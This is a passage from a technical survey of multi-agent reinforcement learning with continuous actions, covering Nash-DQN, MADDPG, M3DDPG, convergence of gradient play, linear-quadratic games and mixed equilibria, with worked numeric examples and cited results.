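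In general-sum linear-quadratic games, each player has its own Riccati equation, which contains the other players' strategies. *Certified Nash Equilibrium Learning for Nonzero-Sum Jump-Diffusion Games* (2026) proves that policy iteration converges to a Nash equilibrium at a geometric rate, but only from a suitable starting point.

### Networks that output a quadratic

Most games are not quadratic overall, but a network can output a different quadratic for each state. *Deep Q-Learning for Nash Equilibria* (Casgrain, Ning and Jaimungal, 2019) does this for general-sum games, using a separate method also named Nash-DQN. The method extends normalized advantage functions, a single-agent method whose Q-function has a closed-form maximum.

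For two players with one-dimensional actions, player 1's Q-function is

Q1(s,a,b) = V1(s) − P(s)(a − μ1(s))² − 2R(s)(a − μ1(s))(b − μ2(s)) − S(s)(b − μ2(s))² + ψ(s)(b − μ2(s))

The networks output V1, μ1, μ2, P, R, S and ψ for each state, and P must be positive. Player 2 has a similar function with the same centers μ1 and μ2. If player 2 plays μ2(s), every term with b disappears, and player 1's best reply is μ1(s). The same holds with the roles reversed, so the pair (μ1, μ2) is a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game by construction. Player 1's value there is V1(s), and the target for a move to s' is simply

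r1 + γ V1(s')

The learner never has to search for an equilibrium, whereas Hu and Wellman's Nash Q-learning must do so after every move. The linear-quadratic game fits this form exactly. With the signs reversed for a minimizer, the game's centers are −0.725x and 0.145x.

Casgrain and colleagues tested the method in a simulated market in which five identical traders buy and sell one asset at ten decision points over five hours. Each trade moves the price, so the traders affect one another. The researchers compared the result with fictitious play, in which a trader repeatedly learns a best response to the others' strategies.

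Nash-DQN and fictitious play produced nearly the same trading policies, and replacing one trader's policy with the other method's did not change average rewards by a statistically significant amount over 100 batches of 1,000 simulations. Each round of fictitious play took roughly as much computation as all of Nash-DQN's training. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets* (2025) later applied Nash-DQN to trading in carbon credits.

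The market suits the method well because trading costs grow with the square of the trading rate, which makes each trader's reward concave in its own action, as the quadratic requires. The baseline was also a learned approximation, so its agreement with the method does not show how close either is to an equilibrium.

### Where the quadratic fit breaks

The method needs each player's payoff to be concave in that player's own action. In the (a − b)² game, player 1's payoff is convex in a. The network outputs only a single action for player 1, which player 2 can copy, so player 1 is guaranteed 0 instead of the 1/4 available by randomizing. The same limit applies to any game in which a player has to randomize.

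**Several good actions.** Suppose a driver can steer around an obstacle to the left (−1) or right (+1) for a reward of 1, while going straight (0) causes a crash and earns 0. If the three points are weighted equally, the best-fitting quadratic that doesn't bend upward is a flat line at 2/3, which predicts the same reward for crashing as for turning safely.

**Exploration far from the equilibrium.** The quadratic is a good approximation near its center, but the learner fits it to all the actions it tried. Suppose the payoff is −a² + 0.5a³ for actions between −1 and 1, with its peak at 0. If the data are spread evenly over that range, the best-fitting quadratic has its peak at 0.15. Halving the range reduces this error to about 0.04, but the learner then gets no data on actions outside the narrower range.

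Casgrain and colleagues found that minimizing the loss directly sometimes gave inaccurate policies, because the linear term ψ had a different scale from the other outputs. They added a penalty on ψ and set its strength to 100 after comparing average losses. Their loss uses the same value network for the current and next states, with no target network. If the optimizer differentiates through both values, this is the residual method, which is biased when transitions are random, as they are here because the asset price moves randomly.

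Casgrain and colleagues call the restricted shape of the Q-function a drawback, although they find it flexible enough in most cases. They do not prove that training converges. Replacing the equilibrium solver with a formula satisfies the fifth premise, but the network still shares weights between states, and the general-sum Bellman operator may still fail to contract.

### Convergence proofs for compact action sets

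Two single-agent proofs cover Q-learning when the actions form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Continuous actions also break the fourth premise, because no learner can try every action in a range. Both proofs address this by treating nearby actions as similar.

Carden (2014), in *Convergence of a Q-learning Variant for Continuous States and Actions*, estimates Q(s,a) as a weighted average of all past targets, giving more weight to targets from state-action pairs near (s,a). For any tolerance, if the weights are concentrated on a small enough neighborhood and the learner runs long enough, every estimate will be within that tolerance of the true value with probability 1. The theorem requires average rewards and transition probabilities to vary smoothly, and the learner to have some chance of trying every part of the state and action space. Each target also requires the exact maximum of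 Q over all actions, which is hard to compute when Q has many peaks.

Like Gordon's averagers, the smoothing step can't increase the largest error. Replacing the maximum with the value of a zero-sum game would keep this property, which suggests that the result extends to two players. But Carden's proof compares the learner with an artificial single-agent problem built from its past moves, and a two-player version would need an artificial game instead.

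Kara, Saldi and Yüksel (2021), in *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces*, put a grid on both states and actions and run tabular Q-learning. The block containing the current state doesn't fully determine the probabilities of the next block, so they treat the block as an imperfect observation of the true state. They prove that the table still converges and that its policy becomes optimal as the grid gets finer.

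*Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Space Stochastic Games* (2023) lists the conditions, which are mild: the cost is continuous and bounded, the next-state distribution varies continuously, play keeps returning to the same regions, and learning rates shrink with the number of visits.

*General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* (Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel, 2024) proves that an equilibrium of a fine enough finite model is an approximate equilibrium of the original game. For zero-sum games, it is enough that a small change in the actions shifts the distribution of the next state only a little, as it does under the rule x' = x + u + v. For general-sum games, the probability of every set of next states must change continuously with the actions. The same rule fails this condition because a slight change in u can make the probability of landing exactly on 0 jump from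 1 to 0. Adding smooth random noise to the next state would fix this.

Their theorem is about the finite model, which someone who knows the rules could build, and not about a learning algorithm. Proving that minimax-Q converges on a grid would require combining this theorem with a two-player version of the result by Kara and colleagues. Even then, the guarantee would hold only as the grid gets finer, while the matrix grows as k^(2d).

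Sample bounds are available for games with continuous states and finite action sets. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) describes methods for zero-sum games of this kind that need on the order of 1/ε² samples to reach an accuracy of ε, the same dependence on ε as the best methods for finite games.

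## Continuous actions with learned policies

A Q-network that is quadratic in the action has a formula for its best action, but most Q-functions don't. The usual remedy is to train a second network, the actor, which takes the state and outputs an action. The Q-network, now called the critic, scores that action, and training moves the actor toward actions with higher scores.

### The deterministic policy gradient

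Start with a single learner whose actor outputs the action μ(s;θ), where θ is the actor's list of weights. The chain rule gives the effect of the weights on the score:

∇_θ Q(s, μ(s;θ)) = ∇_θ μ(s;θ) · ∂Q(s,a)/∂a, with the slope taken at a = μ(s;θ)

Suppose the actor has one weight, which is its action a, and the critic's score for that action is −(a − 0.5)². If a is 0.2, the slope of the score is 0.6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the action to 0.26.

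The weights also determine all later actions, which changes Q itself. The policy's value is V(s) = Q(s, μ(s;θ)), and differentiating everything that depends on θ gives

∇_θ V(s) = ∇_θ μ(s;θ) · ∂Q(s,a)/∂a + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,μ(s;θ)) ∇_θ V(s')

The last term is the same gradient one move later, so substituting the formula into itself repeatedly leaves a discounted sum of the first term over all the states the policy visits. The learner can therefore average the first term over visited states without computing how θ changes Q. This is the deterministic policy gradient. It uses the slope of Q in a, so it requires continuous actions.

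Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) uses neural networks for the actor and the critic, with a replay buffer and a slowly updated target copy of each network. The critic's target is r + γ Q(s', μ(s';θ⁻); w⁻), where the target actor's action replaces the max over actions in Q-learning. The actor's gradient is averaged over states sampled from the buffer, which come from older policies, so it only approximates the true gradient.

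### Critics that see both actions

In a zero-sum game, two actors can share one critic Q(s,a,b;w). *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) writes the updates as simultaneous gradient ascent and descent. Player 1 changes its weights to raise Q, player 2 changes its weights to lower Q, and the critic trains on the target

r + γ Q(s', μ1(s';θ1⁻), μ2(s';θ2⁻); w⁻)

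This target evaluates the actions that the two actors currently choose instead of using a matrix-game value. The critic therefore learns the value of the current pair of policies and has to relearn it whenever either actor changes.

MADDPG, the multi-agent version of DDPG, is more general. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives each player its own critic, trained on that player's reward, so the players' rewards can be related in any way. Each critic takes all the players' actions as input, but each actor uses only its own observations, and the critics are needed only during training.

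Old moves in the buffer stay valid when the players' policies change, as with other joint Q-functions. Lowe and colleagues give this as a main reason for the design.

To compute the critic's targets, however, a player needs the other players' policies. Lowe and colleagues tried a version in which each player learns to predict those policies from the others' observed actions. In a cooperative task, the predictions were sometimes far from the true policies, but the players succeeded as often as when they were given the true policies.

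### The 2017 tests

The test games take place in a simple simulated plane where disc-shaped agents push each other and sometimes send messages. In a cooperative task, one agent had to tell another which landmark to visit. Agents trained with MADDPG reached the right landmark in 84.0% of episodes, compared with 32.0% for DDPG with separate learners and between 13.6% and 24.8% for four other independent methods.

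The most relevant competitive game is physical deception. Two agents know which of two landmarks is the target, and an adversary has to guess by watching them. The agents do best by covering both landmarks. The table shows how often each side got close to the target:

| Agents trained with | Adversary trained with | Agents succeed | Adversary succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% |
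| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% |

MADDPG is better in both roles. The results are less uniform in a chase where three predators pursue a faster prey. When the prey was 30% faster, MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. When the prey was twice as fast as the predators, MADDPG predators touched MADDPG prey less often than DDPG predators did (0.20 times per episode against 0.30). Each method had only three training runs in this game. Lowe and colleagues matched trained policies against each other but did not train new opponents to exploit them, so the scores don't measure a Nash gap.

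### Gradient steps that circle the solution

Two actors can fail to settle even if their critic is perfect. Let the payoff be ab, where player 1 chooses a to raise it and player 2 chooses b to lower it. The solution is a = b = 0. The slopes are b for player 1 and a for player 2, so with step size η the players update

a ← a + ηb and b ← b − ηa

Starting from a = 1 and b = 0 with η = 0.1, the next points are (1, −0.1) and (0.99, −0.2). The players spiral away from the solution, completing a lap about every 63 steps. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η², or 1.01, so after 1,000 steps the distance itself has grown by a factor of about 145.

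Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, derive this factor and compare other update rules on the same payoff. With η = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1, the results are:

| Update | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Both players step at once | 145 |
| Player 2 steps after seeing player 1's new action | between 0.97 and 1.03 |
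| Extragradient | 0.007 |

Alternating steps keep a² + b² + ηab constant, so the players stay on a closed curve. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves that such steps stay bounded and cycle in zero-sum games of this kind. The average of the points approaches the solution, but when the players are neural networks, averaging each network's weights over the steps is not the same as averaging its actions.

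In extragradient, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and then applies that gradient to its original position. On this payoff, the squared distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − η² + η⁴ per step. The method needs two gradients per update, but Gidel and colleagues also describe a version that reuses the previous trial gradient. *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (2019) explains that both versions work because each approximates a step that uses the gradient at its own endpoint.

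A smaller step size alone only delays the problem. With η = 0.01, the distance still grows 145-fold, but it takes about 100,000 steps.

### Unequal learning rates

Unequal learning rates don't stop the circling on ab either. If the players use rates η₁ and η₂, the orbit becomes an ellipse that grows by a factor of √(1 + η₁η₂) per step. Rates of 0.1 and 0.001 therefore make it grow as fast as two equal rates of 0.01 would.

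The players' relative learning rates matter when the payoff is curved. Suppose player 1 chooses a to maximize a² + 2ab + ½b², and player 2 chooses b to minimize it. With equal small learning rates, the players spiral away from (0, 0). If player 2 learns ten times as fast, b stays close to player 2's best reply, −2a, so player 1 faces a payoff of roughly −a² and settles at 0. The point (0, 0) is the solution of the game in which player 1 commits first and player 2 reacts. It is not an equilibrium when they move simultaneously, because player 1 could earn a² by moving away from 0 while b stays at 0.

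*Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows that unequal learning rates change both the speed of learning and which starting points lead to a given equilibrium. In its examples, the player that learns more slowly tends to get the better outcome.

Unequal learning rates can also make a proof possible. In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020) study zero-sum Markov games with finitely many actions, where each player sees only its own actions and rewards. They prove that the slower player's policies are close to equilibrium on average over training. For accuracy ε, the slower player's learning rate scales as ε^10.5 and the faster player's as ε^6. If the constants are equal, the faster player's rate is about 30,000 times the slower player's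 at ε = 0.1. The guarantee doesn't cover the faster player's policies, and the players have to agree in advance who will be slow. Two-timescale Q-learning also uses separate speeds, but there each player had a fast and a slow set of weights.

### M3DDPG and a slightly worse opponent

An actor that trains against one opponent may learn a reply that works only against that opponent. M3DDPG, the minimax variant of MADDPG, trains each player as if the others were hostile. *ROMAX* (2021) gives its objective, which for two players is

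max over θ1 of min over b of Q1(s, μ1(s;θ1), b)

where b ranges over a set of possible opponent actions. Finding this minimum for a neural network is generally intractable, so M3DDPG takes the opponent's action and moves it one gradient step in the direction that lowers Q1. Player 1 then improves its own action against the shifted one.

In the game with payoff (a − b)², suppose a = 0.8 and b = 0.5. One gradient step of size 0.1 shifts b to 0.56 and lowers the payoff from 0.09 to about 0.058. The worst case is b = 0.8, where the payoff is 0. *ROMAX* makes the same criticism in general, arguing that one step finds only a nearby bad case, so the policy may still fail against an opponent with a very different strategy.

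The shift can also help convergence. On the payoff ab, if both players use a shift equal to their learning rate and treat the shifted action as fixed, M3DDPG's update is exactly the extragradient step, so it would converge where plain MADDPG spirals outward. This calculation assumes exact critics and doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks.

M3DDPG assumes that other agents are hostile, which is wrong outside zero-sum games. Foe learners get too little in the café game for the same reason. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) describes M3DDPG as useful in very competitive games but too pessimistic in cooperative and mixed ones.

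### Why zero-sum linear-quadratic games are easier

Linear-quadratic games are convenient for testing policy gradients because each actor is a matrix of weights that multiplies the state, and Riccati equations give the equilibrium to compare against. Policy gradient results differ sharply between general-sum and zero-sum games.

Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, study the general-sum case with exact gradients. They prove that both gradients vanish only at Nash equilibria, so the players can't settle anywhere else. But the players may not settle at all, because in some games the equilibrium attracts them from some directions and repels them in others. Players who start at random near such an equilibrium almost surely move away from it, however small their steps.

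To see how common this is, they generated 1,000 random games for each setting of the costs and controls, with two state variables and two weights per player. Between 0% and 25% of the games had such an equilibrium, depending on the setting. They also simulated two of these games from starting points within 0.25 of the equilibrium. In both, the players drifted into a cycle, and their average policies did not match the equilibrium either.

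*Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proves convergence for a nested scheme. The minimizer trains until it has a best reply to the maximizer's current weights, the maximizer takes one gradient step, and the process repeats. If a step takes the maximizer's weights outside a safe set, the algorithm moves them back, which keeps the state from growing without bound. The average squared size of the maximizer's steps, divided by the learning rate, falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps. Near the equilibrium, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

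Nesting isn't the main reason for the difference, as a simpler example with two numbers shows. Suppose player 1 chooses x to minimize ½x² + 2xy and player 2 chooses y to minimize ½y² + 2xy, both by simultaneous gradient descent. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), and each player's objective is convex in its own action. But at x = 0.01 and y = −0.01, each player lowers its objective by moving its action further from 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, x grows by 10% per step and exceeds 100 after 100 steps.

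In the zero-sum version, player 1 minimizes ½x² + 2xy − ½y² and player 2 maximizes it. The curvature in each player's own action is unchanged, but player 2's response to x now has the opposite sign. The cross effects cancel in the total change in distance from the equilibrium, so only the curvature draws the players inward, and each step shrinks the distance by about 8%. In any zero-sum game, the players' effects on each other's gradients are equal and opposite, so an equilibrium can't repel the players in the way Mazumdar and colleagues describe. In a general-sum game, the two effects are unrelated and can reinforce each other.

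Curvature also explains why gradient updates in these games don't circle forever as they do when the payoff is ab. If each player has a small penalty on its own action, so that the payoff is ab − 0.1a² + 0.1b², each simultaneous step of size 0.1 multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 0.97 instead of 1.01. Linear-quadratic games include such penalties by definition.

This suggests that simultaneous steps should often work in the zero-sum case. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the nested scheme, a version with only a few inner steps, and simultaneous steps all reached the equilibrium, even in a game that violated one of the proof's assumptions. The safe set never affected the updates. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) later proved convergence without a safe set for a leader-follower method.

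Zhang and colleagues assume two things besides the zero-sum structure. First, the maximizer's penalty weight must be large enough for a saddle point to exist, which was the condition g > p in the worked game. Second, the maximizer's penalty at equilibrium must be smaller than the state cost. The worked game with g = 5 meets both conditions.

Hambly, Xu and Yang proved that a form of policy gradient also converges in general-sum games if the game has a fixed number of moves and enough random noise. *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) proposes policy iteration instead, which converged much faster than policy gradient in the paper's experiments.

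### Four networks and their errors

These results assume exact gradients, but MADDPG learns its critics while the actors are changing. With two players, it trains four networks at once and keeps a target copy of each. When player 2's actor changes, the regression targets of player 1's critic change too. Player 1's actor is then updated using the new critic, and that update changes the regression targets of both critics again.

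The actor's update uses the critic's slope with respect to the action, but training fits only the critic's values. Suppose the true value of action a is −a² and the critic's error is 0.01 sin(50a). The critic's values are never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by 0.5. At a = 0.126, the true slope is about −0.25 and the critic's is about +0.25, so the actor moves away from the best action, a = 0.

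An actor trained to maximize estimated scores also tends to find actions whose values the critic overestimates. Because the targets use the actor's choices, the errors accumulate. If fitting adds an overestimate of 0.1 at the chosen action in every state, and no data correct it, the total error approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2 at the discount factor of 0.95 that Lowe and colleagues used. Two separate critics can also both overestimate values, as the networks in competitive Pong did.

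When MADDPG updates player 1's actor, it recomputes player 1's action but takes player 2's action from the replay buffer. This also adds a delay, since the stored action may come from an older policy. *3DPG* (2022) points out that the actor is then trained against the random exploration in the stored actions, although the opponent will not act randomly after training. *3DPG* instead computes the other players' actions from their policies.

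Responding to old actions also makes circling worse. Suppose the payoff is ab, the learning rate is 0.1, and each player responds to a running average that moves a tenth of the way toward the opponent's current action at each step. The distance from the solution then grows by 3.2% per step in the long run, compared with 0.5% when the players respond to current actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists stale replay data, critic overfitting and non-stationarity as MADDPG's weak points.

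### How these methods fare now

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that MADDPG is no longer widely used because newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better, but that many of these methods adopted its joint critic.

Recent tests agree, though most of them involve cooperative tasks. In *CAMAR* (2025), a benchmark in which many agents navigate around obstacles and each other, MAPPO and independent PPO performed well across tasks, while MADDPG's performance dropped quickly. Giving each agent its own critic barely changed MADDPG's scores with eight agents. MADDPG's performance probably dropped because its critic's input grows with the number of agents, which matters much less with two players.

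*Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) shrinks that input by giving each critic data from only a limited number of other agents. This improved learning in cooperative tasks. In two competitive games from the 2017 set, it learned somewhat faster than MADDPG but reached similar rewards.

The newest methods for continuous actions use diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into an action through a learned transformation. *Diffusing to Coordinate* (2026) and *Flowing Faster to Coordinate* (2026) compare such methods with newer actor-critic algorithms, but not with MADDPG or M3DDPG. In most of their tasks, the agents control different joints of one simulated robot, so the results give little evidence of how exploitable the policies would be against an opponent.

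### When the equilibrium is mixed

A deterministic actor, like a network that outputs a quadratic, gives only one action per state. This is a problem in the (a − b)² game, where player 1 has to randomize between 0 and 1 to guarantee 1/4. Suppose two deterministic actors start at a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 and train with a learning rate of 0.1. Player 1 increases a to move away from b, and player 2 increases b at the same speed. After 20 steps, player 1 reaches 1 and can go no further, and player 2 then closes the gap.

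Both slopes are now zero, so training stops with a payoff of 0. But player 1 could earn 1 by jumping to action 0, so the Nash gap is 1. Following its own gradient has led player 1 to its worst possible action, an outcome that Chasnov and colleagues also warn about. If noise pushes a slightly below b, the chase starts again in the other direction.

Player 1 needs a distribution with two separate peaks, so adding noise to the actor's output is not enough. A bell-shaped distribution around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 0.2 guarantees Player 1 only about 0.04, because it puts most of its probability in the middle. Diffusion and flow policies can represent a distribution with two peaks, but training may not find it.

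Lowe and colleagues' policy ensembles offer a simpler way to randomize. Each player trains several actors and picks one at random at the start of each episode. In the (a − b)² game, if player 1's two actors start at 0.6 and 0.7, they reach the equilibrium. Player 2 moves toward their average, which lies between them, so one actor moves to 0 and the other to 1, and player 2 settles at 1/2. In a longer game, the opponent could tell from the early moves which actor it is facing. Two equally likely actors also can't represent a strategy that needs probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4.

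The measured benefits of ensembles varied. In a game where an adversary tries to keep an agent away from a landmark, an adversary with three actors held the landmark against a single-policy agent for an average of 8.35 frames, versus 7.94 with one actor. In the chase game, giving the prey two actors instead of one cut single-policy predators' catches from 0.201 to 0.125 per episode.
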